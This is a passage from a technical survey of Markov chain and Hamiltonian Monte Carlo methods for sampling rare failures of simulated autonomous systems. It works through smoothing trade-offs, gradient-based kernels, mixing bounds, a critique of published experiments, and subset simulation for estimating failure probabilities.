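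Neither correction can recover a mode that the chain never visited, or fix the proportions between modes if each chain has stayed in the first one it reached. Suppose the toy system fails above 5 and below $-5.5$, so that the left tail holds about 6% of the failures. An engineer draws many starting points from the nominal distribution and runs a short chain from each with $\epsilon = 0.1$. If each chain moves to the tail nearer its starting point, about 40% of them end up on the left. After the engineer discards the safe states, about a third of the remaining samples come from the left tail, five times the correct share.

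### The trade-off in the toy problem

In the original toy problem, with failures above 5 and below $-5$, the share $f$ has a closed form. For a safe $x$ between 0 and 5, completing the square gives

$$-\frac{(5-x)^2}{2\epsilon}-\frac{x^2}{2} = -\frac{25}{2(1+\epsilon)} - \frac{1}{2s^2}\left(x-\frac{5}{1+\epsilon}\right)^2, \qquad s^2=\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon} .$$

On each side, the smoothed density in the safe region is therefore a piece of a normal curve with its peak at $5/(1+\epsilon)$. This peak always lies in the safe region, because moving slightly inward from the boundary costs almost nothing in distance and gains nominal density. Integrating both sides gives the total weight of the safe trajectories,

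$$S = 2s\,e^{-25/(2(1+\epsilon))}\big[\Phi(5s)-\Phi(-5s/\epsilon)\big], \qquad f = \frac{p}{p+S},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. At $x = 0$, midway between the modes, the density relative to that at the boundary is $\exp(12.5 - 12.5/\epsilon)$. The last column of the table is for a converged random-walk chain whose steps have standard deviation 1, and comes from integrating its rate of accepted moves between the two sides.

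| $\epsilon$ | Peak of the smoothed density | Share of samples that fail | Density midway, relative to boundary | Average steps between changes of side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 4.95 | 50% | $e^{-1237.5}$ | more than $10^{21}$ |
| 0.1 | 4.55 | 8% | $e^{-112.5}$ | about $10^{14}$ |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 0.2% | $e^{-12.5}$ | about 80,000 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.02% | 1 | about 280 |

The chain samples many failures with the values that Delecki and colleagues recommend, but it stays on one side. With $\epsilon = 1$, it changes sides about 36 times in 10,000 steps, but only about two of those states are failures. No row of the table works for a budget of 10,000 simulations, because the Gaussian smoothing connects the modes only when it is so wide that almost every sample is safe.

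Smoothing at 0.01 or 0.1 still helps within one mode, because the chain can start from a safe trajectory and use information from near misses. The trade-off also applies in higher dimensions. For example, a system might have fifty standard normal disturbances and fail when their sum divided by $\sqrt{50}$ exceeds 5 in absolute value. This scaled sum is standard normal, so the shares and densities in the table stay the same if the distance is the gap between the scaled sum and its limit. The crossing times do not carry over, because they depend on how the chain moves in fifty dimensions.

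### Other smoothing functions

Structural engineers more often smooth with the normal distribution function. *Sequential importance sampling for structural reliability* (Papaioannou, Straub and Papadimitriou) multiplies the nominal density by $\Phi(-G(x)/\sigma)$, where $G$ is a signed safety margin, positive for safe runs and zero or negative for failures, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the transition. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, this factor approaches the failure indicator everywhere except on the boundary, where it is 1/2 for every $\sigma$ (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2019, *Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation*). The exception is harmless if the boundary has probability zero.

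This factor rises from 1/2 at the boundary towards 1 deep inside the failure region, so discarding the safe samples leaves too large a share of severe failures. With $\sigma = 0.1$ in the toy problem, the remaining samples would exceed the threshold by 0.21 on average, instead of the true 0.19. Weighting each failing sample by $1/\Phi(-G(x)/\sigma)$ removes this bias. The weights lie between 1 and 2, so they add little variance. Papaioannou and colleagues include them in the last step of their estimator.

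Smoothing with the normal distribution function leaves a larger share of failures than Gaussian smoothing of the same width, 74% against 50% at $\sigma = 0.1$, but it has the same trade-off. At $\sigma = 1$, where the modes are connected, the share falls to 0.08%. *Relaxation-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* also notes that the intermediate probabilities from this smoothing have no direct practical use. They are averages of a smooth factor, not probabilities of any particular outcome.

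*Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) uses a logistic curve instead, in a method that moves a set of points along gradients. The curve is shifted so that the factor is 0.9 at the boundary. The weights of failing samples then differ by at most 11%, but safe trajectories just outside the failure region get more weight.

All of these factors fall at least exponentially with the safety margin. Althaus, Papaioannou and Ullmann (2023), in *Consensus-Based Rare Event Estimation*, got their best results with one that falls much more slowly,

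$$I(G,s)=\frac12\left(1-\frac{sG}{\sqrt{s^2G^2+1}}\right),$$

where $s$ is now a steepness parameter. Their algorithm moves interacting particles and is not a Markov chain sampler, but the toy problem suggests why a slow decay could help a chain as well. For large margins the factor is roughly $1/(4s^2G^2)$, so the ordinary runs around $x = 0$ keep a little weight each, and there are a great many of them.

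With $s = 165$, about half of the smoothed samples are failures, and most of the others lie in the bulk of the nominal distribution. Between the bulk and the failures, the density never drops below about 1/1,300 of its value at the boundary. A random-walk chain with steps of size 1 would move from a tail to the bulk on the order of once in a thousand steps, and from there it could reach either tail. The conflict in the table therefore comes from the Gaussian factor and others like it, not from smoothing in general.

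The right value of $s$ is hard to find because it depends on the failure probability. Moving the thresholds from 5 to 6 makes failures about 290 times rarer, and the share of failures at $s = 165$ drops from a half to about 0.6%. Under the Gaussian smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the same change lowers the share only from 8% to 4%.

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, use no failure boundary. They sample from the nominal density multiplied by $e^{J}$, where the cost $J$ grows with the severity of the outcome. This helps find severe and plausible problems, but the samples do not follow the failure distribution. Doubling $J$ changes which outcomes dominate the samples, even though the system fails in the same cases. To recover the failure distribution, an engineer would have to define a threshold, discard every sample below it, and weight the rest by $e^{-J}$.

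### Choosing epsilon on a budget

The variance $\epsilon$ has the units of the squared distance, so a recommended value means little without them. The range from 0.01 to 0.1 corresponds to standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.32. In the pendulum problem of Delecki and colleagues, the distance is an angle in radians and the pendulum fails at 0.5, so one standard deviation is between a fifth and nearly two-thirds of the angle from upright to failure. In their crosswalk problem, the distance between the car and the pedestrian is in metres, so the same standard deviations are 10 to 32 centimetres. If the pendulum's angle were in degrees, the equivalent range for $\epsilon$ would be 33 to 330.

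Making the distance dimensionless before smoothing is safer. Lipkis and Agogino use a smoothing factor that is exponential in the distance, and they scale the distance to be roughly 1 across the domain. In their example of a drone that must not lose more than 15 metres of altitude, they divide the distance by 15 metres.

The engineer can then choose $\epsilon$ by checking what share of the output samples fail. In the experiments of Delecki and colleagues, this share ranged from 98% for the pendulum to 16% for a simulated lunar lander. With independent samples, the relative error of the estimated share follows the formula for direct Monte Carlo, with $f$ in place of $p$. For 10,000 draws in the toy problem, the error is 1% at $\epsilon = 0.01$, 3.4% at 0.1 and 69% at 1. Correlation between the states of a chain makes all three errors larger.

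Papaioannou and colleagues automate a similar choice. Their method starts with a wide slope and narrows it in stages. At each stage, it chooses the next $\sigma$ so that the weights for moving the current samples to the new distribution have a set coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean). Wagner and colleagues note that this is equivalent to setting a target effective sample size and requires no new simulations, since the margins of the current samples are already known.

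The method stops narrowing when the weights for moving to the hard boundary also meet the target, which is 1.5 in the paper's examples. With Gaussian smoothing, these final weights are either zero or constant, so the method would continue until at least 31% of samples fail. The toy problem reaches that share at $\epsilon \approx 0.026$.

The same calculation can save simulations in a pilot run. An engineer with samples from a chain with $\epsilon = 0.1$ can estimate what share would fail at 0.05 by weighting each sample by $\exp(-10\,d(x)^2/2)$, using the recorded distances. This works for moderate changes in $\epsilon$, but after a large one a few samples carry nearly all the weight.

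None of these rules can detect a missing mode. The toy problem is symmetric, so a chain that stays in the right tail has the same share of failures and spread of weights as one that visits both tails correctly. An engineer who tunes $\epsilon$ until the share looks acceptable may also move it towards values at which the chain can't cross between the tails.

### When the distance function misleads the chain

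Once a chain using the Gaussian smoothing has mixed, discarding its safe samples leaves the same distribution for any distance that is zero exactly when the system fails. But in a finite run, the choice of distance largely determines where the chain goes and how many simulations it wastes.

One problem arises when the distance to failure is often small in ordinary operation. Cars in neighboring lanes routinely pass within a metre of each other. Suppose that half of all runs include such a pass at exactly 1 metre, that the failure probability is one in a million, and that the engineer smooths the minimum separation with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Each of these passes is weighted by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and together they outweigh the failures by more than 3,000 to 1, so the chain would mostly sample normal traffic. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.01 makes the weight negligible, but it also shortens the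 range over which a near miss guides the chain. A better distance would account for whether the cars were on a collision course.

Units also matter when a requirement has several parts. The aircraft rule has limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If robustness is measured in feet, the margin is 50 both for two aircraft at the same altitude 550 feet apart and for two aircraft 150 feet apart with one directly above the other. The first pair exceeds its limit by 10% and the second by 50%, so dividing each margin by its limit before combining them would treat the first pair as much closer to failure.

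A distance can also jump between nearly identical runs. If a perception system detects a pedestrian in one run and misses them in the other, the minimum separation may drop from 2 metres to zero with nothing in between. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the factor at 2 metres is $e^{-20}$, so the boundary is still almost a hard cutoff. Dawson and Fan warn that large discontinuities can hurt gradient-based samplers in practice even when the samplers' convergence theorems hold, and that simulations with rigid contact violate the smoothness assumption in their own analysis.

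The most damaging case is a distance that decreases towards only one kind of failure. Suppose the engineer in the toy problem considers only the right tail and measures the distance of every safe run as $5 - x$, while the simulator still correctly reports failures on both sides. A safe run just inside $-5$ then has a distance of nearly 10 and, at $\epsilon = 0.1$, a factor of about $e^{-500}$. Chains that start near zero all move right. After the engineer discards the safe samples, every remaining sample is a true failure, but the estimated share of failures in the right tail is 100% when the true share is 50%.

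## What do gradient-based kernels gain, and where do they fail?

Smoothing gives safe trajectories a density that rises towards failure. A random-walk kernel uses that density only to accept or reject a proposal, whereas a gradient-based kernel also uses its slope to decide where to propose. The slope helps most with long disturbance trajectories, which have many dimensions. In fifty dimensions, a random step typically moves only about a seventh of its length along any given direction, so few random steps make much progress towards a particular failure.

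### The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm

The simplest gradient-based kernel is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). It adds a push uphill to the random walk and then corrects for the push in the acceptance test. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, use it to find failures of robots and then repair their control policies. For a target density $\pi$ and a step size $\tau$, one step of the chain goes as follows:

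1. Compute the gradient $\nabla\log\pi(x)$ at the current trajectory. The unknown normalising constant drops out, because it only adds a constant to the logarithm.
2. Propose $x' = x + \tau\nabla\log\pi(x) + \sqrt{2\tau}\,\xi$, where each component of $\xi$ is an independent standard normal number.
3. Simulate $x'$ and compute its density and gradient.
4. Accept $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x\mid x')}{\pi(x)\,g(x'\mid x)}\right), \qquad g(x'\mid x)\propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x'-x-\tau\nabla\log\pi(x)\|^2}{4\tau}\right).$$

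The gradient term makes the proposal asymmetric, so the acceptance probability must include the factor $g(x\mid x')/g(x'\mid x)$. If the gradient is zero everywhere, MALA is the same as the random-walk algorithm.

Without smoothing, the gradient makes proposals worse in the toy problem. Inside the failure region, it comes only from the nominal density, which increases as $x$ approaches 0, so it pushes proposals towards safe trajectories. At $x = 5.2$ the gradient is $-5.2$, so with $\tau = 0.5$ the proposals center on 2.6 and about 99% of them are safe. The random walk with the same noise proposed a safe trajectory only 42% of the time. With Gaussian smoothing at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the gradient for a safe run at $x = 4$ is $+10$ from the smoothing factor and $-4$ from the nominal density, so the net gradient of $+6$ points towards failure.

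### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

MALA draws fresh noise at every step, so it still wanders. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) keeps moving in one direction for many steps before it applies the acceptance test. It gives the trajectory $x$ an artificial momentum $v$ with the same number of components, and assigns each pair an energy

$$H(x,v) = -\log\pi(x) + \tfrac12\|v\|^2 .$$

The first term acts as height on a landscape with valleys where the density is high, and the second as the kinetic energy of a particle sliding over it. To draw a new sample, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

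1. Draw each component of $v$ from the standard normal distribution.
2. Repeat the *leapfrog update* a chosen number of times with step size $h$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \tfrac h2\nabla\log\pi(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + hv, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \tfrac h2\nabla\log\pi(x) .$$

3. Accept the end point $(x',v')$ with probability $\min\big(1, e^{H(x,v)-H(x',v')}\big)$. Otherwise stay at $x$.

Exact motion would conserve $H$, so the algorithm would accept every end point. The leapfrog update only approximates this motion, but it preserves volume and retraces its path exactly when run with the momentum reversed. The acceptance test therefore only has to correct for the change in $H$.

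In the smoothed toy problem at $\epsilon = 0.1$, suppose a step with $h = 0.1$ starts at $x = 3$ and $v = 0.5$. The gradient at 3 is 17, so the first half-update raises $v$ to 1.35 and $x$ moves to 3.135. The gradient there is about 15.5, and the second half-update raises $v$ to about 2.13. The energy falls from 24.63 to 24.56, so the algorithm would accept this point.

A single leapfrog update followed by the acceptance test is MALA with $\tau = h^2/2$. The gain comes from chaining updates, because 16 updates in a steady direction cover a distance of $16h$, while 16 independent random steps typically cover $4h$. But every update needs a new gradient, so one sample requires 16 differentiated simulations.

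### The No-U-Turn sampler

The number of leapfrog updates is hard to choose in advance. A short path is little better than a random walk, and a long one turns round and spends gradients on the way back. The No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS) of Hoffman and Gelman chooses the length as it goes:

1. Draw a momentum, as in HMC.
2. Choose forwards or backwards in time at random, and extend the path in that direction until it has twice as many points.
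3. Keep doubling until the ends start to approach each other. With $x^-, v^-$ at the backward end and $x^+, v^+$ at the forward end, this happens when $(x^+-x^-)\cdot v^-$ or $(x^+-x^-)\cdot v^+$ becomes negative. A large energy error also stops the path.
4. Choose the next state at random from the points on the path, with probabilities that keep the target distribution unchanged. If the last extension contained a U-turn of its own, leave it out.

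Three doublings take 7 gradient evaluations, and ten doublings, a common upper limit in software, take 1,023. Most implementations also tune $h$ during the initial part of the run. Engineers who plan a campaign by the number of NUTS samples can therefore underestimate how much simulation they need by a factor of ten or more.

### Gradients through a simulator

The gradient has to describe how a change in any disturbance affects the distance to failure at the end of the run. If the simulator computes each state from the last one by $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_t)$, the chain rule gives

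$$\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x} .$$

$F$ includes the vehicle, its controller and the environment. For a system that steers by camera, it also includes the program that draws the camera image.

Automatic differentiation applies this rule to the simulator's code. In reverse mode, the computer runs the simulation once, stores the intermediate values, and works backwards to get all the derivatives in one pass. Finite differences would need one extra simulation per component, or about 51 runs for a pendulum trajectory. Reverse mode avoids these extra runs but uses a lot of memory.

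Dawson and colleagues timed simulations with and without derivatives on eleven tasks. Computing derivatives made a simulation take between 1.1 and 4.7 times as long. The smallest increase was for a robot grasping an object and the largest for a drone flying by camera among moving obstacles. They wrote their own simulator and renderer because CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is not differentiable.

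The saving in steps has to make up for the time spent computing these gradients. Dawson and Fan report that their gradient-based sampler needed up to two times fewer iterations than a random walk, but that gradients typically made the run two to three times longer. They consider the faster convergence enough to compensate, especially on larger problems, but halving the iterations would at best offset the added time. Their comparison also measured the quality of the repaired designs, not how closely the samples followed a target distribution.

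If the simulator doesn't provide derivatives, an engineer can fit a differentiable surrogate to recorded simulations. The leapfrog update remains reversible and volume-preserving with the surrogate's gradient, so the chain keeps the correct target distribution as long as the acceptance test uses the real simulator. An inaccurate surrogate then only lowers the acceptance rate. Each proposal requires one real simulation, however many leapfrog steps it takes. Dawson and colleagues doubt that learned models of a whole system suit rare events, because including enough failures in the training data is difficult. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) instead trains a generative model to propose failures of a black-box simulator.

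### Mixing bounds for smooth log-concave targets

*Log-concave sampling* (2018) bounds the number of steps MALA needs on *smooth and strongly log-concave* targets, whose negative log density has curvature between two positive limits in every direction. If $d$ is the dimension and the condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the larger limit to the smaller, MALA comes within total variation distance $\delta$ of the target in order $\kappa d\log(1/\delta)$ steps.

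Wu, Schmidler and Chen (2021), in *Minimax Mixing Time of the Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm for Log-Concave Sampling*, lower this to $\kappa\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors. They also construct a target for which MALA needs that many steps, so no better bound holds for the whole class. Their result requires a *warm start*, meaning a starting distribution whose density is nowhere more than a fixed multiple of the target density. It therefore does not cover a chain started from a single failing trajectory.

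The more optimistic rate of $d^{1/3}$, which is the conventional view, comes from a limit in which the dimension goes to infinity. That limit also requires stringent assumptions about the target distribution, according to Chewi, Lu and colleagues (*Optimal dimension dependence of the Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm*, 2020).

The theory for NUTS covers a narrower class of targets. Bou-Rabee and Oberdörster (2024), in *Mixing of the No-U-Turn Sampler and the Geometry of Gaussian Concentration*, prove that its mixing time on a standard normal target grows as $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the chain starts where the target concentrates. Going from 50 to 500 components would multiply $d^{1/4}$ by 1.8, compared with 3.2 for $\sqrt d$. They also found that the rule for choosing path lengths can fail when a path loops back on itself. *A Theoretical Comparison of No-U-Turn Sampler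 Variants* (2026) also analyzes mixing time only for Gaussian targets.

Some smoothed failure distributions meet the conditions for MALA. One comes from the example with fifty disturbances, changed so that the system fails only when the scaled sum exceeds 5. With Gaussian smoothing, the curvature lies between 1 and $1+1/\epsilon$, so $\kappa$ is 11 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 101 at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Before constants and logarithmic factors, $\kappa\sqrt d$ is about 78 steps for the larger $\epsilon$ and 714 for the smaller, and either could fit a budget of thousands.

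Adding the second failure region, below $-5$, breaks the assumptions of log-concavity and smoothness, because the density then has two peaks and the slope of its logarithm jumps from $-5/\epsilon$ to $+5/\epsilon$ midway between them. With a real simulator, even one failure mode may not satisfy them, because the distance to failure depends on the disturbances in a complicated way. The unsmoothed failure distribution is never smooth at the boundary. Relaxing strong log-concavity also increases the number of steps required. For weakly log-concave targets, *Log-concave sampling* gives a rate of $d^2/\delta^{1.5}$ for a modified MALA, which is 2.5 million steps for $d = 50$ and $\delta = 0.01$, before constants.

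Dawson and Fan build on a theorem that allows some departures from log-concavity. They assume that the gradient of the cost changes at a rate of at most $L$, and that the nominal density is strongly log-concave, with curvature at least $m > L$, outside a ball of radius $R$. The number of steps then grows only polynomially with the dimension, as $d^2\log(1/\delta)$ up to logarithmic factors. But the full bound in their appendix contains the factor $e^{40LR^2}$. When $LR^2 = 1$, that factor is about $2\times10^{17}$.

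When the nominal distribution is standard normal, $R$ can be zero, which removes the factor. But then $m = 1$, and a cost with $L < 1$ is too gently curved to create a second peak, so the theorem covers only single-mode targets. Gaussian smoothing gives $L \ge 1/\epsilon$ in the toy problem, far above $m$ at the recommended values of $\epsilon$. The bound therefore does not justify a multimodal failure search with a few thousand simulations.

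### Narrow smoothing and distant modes

The leapfrog update becomes unstable when $h$ exceeds twice the standard deviation of the target in its narrowest direction. On the safe side of the smoothed boundary, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$. Other directions still have a standard deviation of 1, and a path must run for a time of about 1.6 (a quarter of an oscillation) to reach a nearly independent point in them. Narrower smoothing therefore requires smaller steps and more updates per sample. The logistic factor used by Ehre and colleagues causes a similar problem because the gradient of its logarithm grows as $1/\sigma$.

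The table gives rough figures for the fifty-dimensional problem with one failure region when $h$ is half the stability limit. The last column is the number of paths that 10,000 gradients allow, multiplied by the share of smoothed samples that fail.

| $\epsilon$ | Largest stable $h$ | Gradients per path | Share that fail | Failures per 10,000 gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 5 | 8% | about 150 |
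| 0.01 | 0.20 | 16 | 50% | about 310 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 157 | 94% | about 60 |

Tightening the smoothing helps at first because fewer samples are safe. After that, the longer paths add more computation than the tighter smoothing saves. Long unstable simulations can reduce the sampler's step size further. If every time step magnifies a small deviation by 10%, the deviation grows by a factor of 117 over fifty time steps, and the gradients grow accordingly.

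In the toy problem, HMC is worse than a random walk at crossing between two failure regions. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the point midway between the tails lies 113.6 units of energy above the minimum in either region. Since the motion conserves energy, a particle starting at a minimum needs a momentum above 15 toward the other region to cross, and the chance of drawing one is about $10^{-51}$. A random walk with steps of standard deviation 1 can jump over part of the gap, so it crosses once in about $10^{14}$ steps, which is still too rare to see in practice.

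The extra dimensions in the fifty-dimensional version do not help HMC, because only the momentum along the scaled sum matters, and it still has a standard normal distribution. The gradient also points back towards the nearer tail until the particle passes the midpoint.

### The 2023 experiments

Delecki and colleagues ran the most direct test of HMC on failure sampling. They used an existing implementation of NUTS with Gaussian smoothing and derivatives from automatic differentiation. They started several chains at different trajectories, drew 1,000 samples from each, and pooled the results. The three systems were:

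- **Inverted pendulum (10 chains).** A neural network applied torques of up to 2 newton-metres to keep the pendulum within 0.5 radians of vertical.
- **Pedestrian crossing (20 chains).** A car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. Any collision was a failure.
- **Lunar lander (30 chains).** The lander received noisy measurements of its rotation rate, horizontal speed and altitude, and failed if it touched down faster than 6 metres per second. An optimiser searched for a starting point for each chain.

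The baselines were direct Monte Carlo and Particle Gibbs, an MCMC method that needs no gradients. Particle Gibbs simulates many partial trajectories in parallel (1,000 here), repeatedly copies the promising ones, and keeps the chain's current trajectory among them. All methods drew the same number of samples on each system.

The coverage column in the table describes how widely the failures spread over the space of disturbance trajectories. For $n$ grid points with spacing $g$, it is

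$$C = 1-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{\min(r_j,g)}{g},$$

where $r_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest sampled failure. It is zero if no failure lies within $g$ of any grid point, and one if every grid point coincides with a failure. The last column is a recalculation from the failure rate, the number of samples and the run time.

| System and method | Samples that fail | Coverage | Minutes | Failures per second, published | Failures per second, recalculated |
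| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, HMC | 98% | 0.75 | 22 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Pendulum, Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 0.00021 | 27 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| Pendulum, direct Monte Carlo | 0.3% | 0.024 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Crossing, HMC | 78% | 0.020 | 40 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Crossing, Particle Gibbs | 17% | 0.00001 | 40 | 0.0065 | 1.4 |
| Crossing, direct Monte Carlo | 0.05% | $10^{-9}$ | 3 | 0.85 | 0.056 |
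| Lander, HMC | 16% | 0.21 | 375 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Lander, Particle Gibbs | 0.024% | 0.0032 | 810 | 0.000033 | 0.00015 |
| Lander, direct Monte Carlo | 0.003% | 0.000015 | 13 | 0.17 | 0.0012 |

HMC produced far more failures than either baseline, and more varied ones. In the crossing scenario, both baselines found only collisions caused by sensor noise. HMC also found cases in which the pedestrian moved sideways, including some where the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. For the lander, HMC found a pattern in which small errors first make the altitude look too low, then a larger error makes it look too high just when the lander needs more thrust.

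Some of the published rates do not fit the rest of the table. The direct Monte Carlo rates are about 5, 15 and 150 times higher than the failure rates and run times imply. They would fit if direct Monte Carlo had used roughly 48,000, 306,000 and 4.4 million simulations, but the stated numbers are 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. The Particle Gibbs rate for the crossing is about 200 times lower than its failure rate and run time imply. Delecki and colleagues conclude that HMC finds failures 5 to 10 times faster than the baselines. If the failure rates, sample counts and run times are right, HMC instead finds them about 30, 120 and 190 times faster than direct Monte Carlo, though the last figure rests on about one direct Monte Carlo failure.

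Under the same assumption, one HMC sample took as long as 11, 13 and 29 plain simulations on the three systems. Comparing failures per second is therefore fairer than comparing the methods at equal numbers of samples, which favors HMC.

### What a high failure rate leaves open

A sampler could reach a failure rate of 100% by returning the same failing trajectory 10,000 times. The coverage measure would detect this, but it gives higher scores to samples spread evenly over the space, regardless of how probable each region is. An exact sampler would therefore score poorly if the failures clustered in a small part of the space. A method that finds more failures also tends to score higher simply because it has more points.

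The pendulum results allow a rough check of HMC's accuracy. Direct Monte Carlo failures are exact draws from the failure distribution, so their average log density should match that of an accurate MCMC sample. The averages were $-18.4$ for direct Monte Carlo and $-24.7$ for HMC. With about 30 failures and a reported spread of 3.0, the direct Monte Carlo average has a standard error of only about 0.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

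The chains may instead have sampled the two directions of falling in the wrong proportions. Delecki and colleagues report that the average log density in the HMC sample was $-28.1$ for falls in the positive direction and $-17.4$ for falls in the negative direction. The overall average was $-24.7$, so about two-thirds of the HMC failures were positive. If the same two directional averages held for exact draws, the direct Monte Carlo average would imply that only about a tenth were positive. Chains that stay on the side they first reach would produce this kind of error, although two averages aren't enough to prove that this happened. The same check isn't possible for the crossing, because the published average for direct Monte Carlo is higher than the published maximum.

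The HMC runs also give no failure probability. The only estimates come from direct Monte Carlo, which gives about 0.3% for the pendulum (relative error 18%) and about 0.05% for the crossing (relative error 32%). These failures are hundreds or thousands of times more common than one in a million, so the experiments do not test HMC on failures that rare.

### Contacts and discrete decisions

Automatic differentiation follows the branch of the program that the simulation took. If the car detected the pedestrian and braked, the derivative contains no information about the nearby noise value at which detection fails, because the derivative of the yes-or-no decision is zero wherever it exists.

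Delecki and colleagues ran into this problem with the lander, whose original controller looked up its actions in a table. They trained a neural network to imitate the table and differentiated the network. The method therefore finds failures of the network, and an engineer who cares about the original controller would have to rerun each one with the table.

Cameras cause similar jumps when one object moves in front of another. In the camera-based tests of Dawson and colleagues, ordinary gradient-based optimisation did no better than a method without gradients, possibly because occlusions made the gradients erratic. They attribute MALA's greater robustness to its acceptance test, which can reject the large steps that bad gradients cause. They also suggest blurring the scene to smooth the gradients. An engineer can limit the error this introduces by using the blurred scene only for the leapfrog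 updates and the original scene for the acceptance test, as with a surrogate.

### Kernels built for discontinuities

Some versions of HMC handle jumps in the density directly. Reflective HMC treats the failure boundary as a wall and reverses the perpendicular part of the momentum when a path hits it. For a finite jump of $\Delta$ in $-\log\pi$, a related version lets the path cross if its perpendicular momentum $v_\perp$ satisfies $v_\perp^2/2 > \Delta$, and reduces that momentum to $\sqrt{v_\perp^2-2\Delta}$.

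Reflection removes the need for smoothing, so every sample is a failure and the step size is not limited by a narrow slope on the safe side of the failure boundary. But the algorithm has to find where each trial step crosses that boundary. A simulation shows only whether a trajectory fails, so locating the crossing point to within a thousandth of a step by repeated halving takes about ten extra simulations. The algorithm also needs the boundary's orientation, which comes from the gradient of the safety margin. Errors in the crossing point or the orientation can upset the balance of flows that keeps the failure distribution unchanged.

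Reflection also confines the chain completely. In the toy problem, a particle that starts above 5 bounces off the boundary every time and never reaches the other tail, so the chain does not converge to the right distribution even in an infinite run. The random-walk chain would reach that tail after some $10^{23}$ steps, so it still satisfies the ergodic theorem.

Discontinuous HMC needs neither the wall's position nor a gradient for the components that cause jumps. It updates these components one at a time, with momenta drawn from a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back). For component $i$ with momentum $v_i$, it proposes a step of size $h$ in the direction of $v_i$ and computes the rise $\Delta$ in $-\log\pi$. If $|v_i| > \Delta$, the component moves and its momentum shrinks by $\Delta$. Otherwise the component stays put and its momentum reverses. At $x = 5.2$ with $h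 = 0.3$, a move to 4.9 would enter the safe region, where $\Delta$ is infinite, so the momentum reverses. A move to 5.5 has $\Delta = 1.6$ and succeeds with probability $e^{-1.6}$, about 20%.

Each attempted move requires a simulation. In many simulators, a disturbance at any time step can change a later detection or contact, so all fifty components of a trajectory the size of the pendulum's may need to be moved one at a time. One pass through them then takes about fifty simulations, so a budget of 10,000 simulations allows about 200 passes.

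## How can Markov chains yield a failure probability, and how far off is it with few samples?

Markov chains can estimate the failure probability $p$ as a product of conditional probabilities. If a chain samples disturbance trajectories with a distance to failure below 2, the share of its states with a distance below 1 estimates the probability that the distance is below 1 given that it is below 2. Multiplying a series of such conditional probabilities, from the nominal distribution to failure, gives $p$. A chain that samples only failures cannot estimate $p$ by itself, because $p$ cancels from its acceptance test.

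### Subset simulation

Take decreasing thresholds $d_1 > d_2 > \dots > d_m = 0$ and let $F_j$ be the set of trajectories with $d(x) \le d_j$, with $F_0$ containing all trajectories. Each set contains the next, so

$$p = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(F_j \mid F_{j-1}) .$$

Six factors of 0.1 give $10^{-6}$, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate a probability of 0.1 reasonably well. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck turned this identity into an algorithm, subset simulation, in 2001. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, set it out in detail. In terms of the distance to failure, it works as follows:

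1. Draw $N$ independent trajectories from the nominal distribution and simulate them.
2. Sort the distances and place the next threshold so that a chosen share $p_0$ of the samples, usually 0.1, lies below it.
3. Use those $Np_0$ samples as seeds. From each seed, run a Markov chain of $1/p_0$ states (counting the seed) that targets the nominal distribution restricted to trajectories below the threshold. The level again holds $N$ samples.
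4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a share $p_0$ of the samples fail. If $N_F$ samples fail after $j$ thresholds, report $\hat p = p_0^{\,j}\,N_F/N$.

In the toy problem with two tails, exact thresholds would lie at $|x| = 1.64$, 2.58, 3.29, 3.89, 4.42 and 4.89. About 57% of the samples beyond the last threshold fail, which gives a failure probability of $0.57 \times 10^{-6}$.

The seeds also make it less of a problem that a chain may never leave the first tail it reaches. The initial draws fall on both sides of zero, so about half the seeds start on each side and no chain has to cross the gap. With 1,000 samples per level, each selection of 100 seeds still shifts this balance at random by about 5 percentage points. After six selections, the share in the right tail has a standard deviation of about 12 points, or more if the chains mix slowly. This drift doesn't affect the estimate of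 $p$, because the conditional probabilities are the same in both tails.

Long trajectories need a special kernel. With fifty standard normal disturbances and steps of standard deviation 1 in each, the ordinary Metropolis density test accepts about one proposal in a thousand. Au and Beck's *modified Metropolis* algorithm tests each component separately against its own one-dimensional density, so about 70% of the components move. It then simulates the combined trajectory once and accepts it if its distance is below the threshold. The disturbances must be independent under the nominal distribution.

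Zuev and colleagues recommend a step size at which the chains accept 30% to 50% of the simulated candidates. In two test problems with 1,000 dimensions and a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, the best step sizes reduced the relative error by about a fifth compared with steps of standard deviation 1. They tune the step size during a run but change it only between chains, so that each chain keeps a fixed kernel.

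### The error formula

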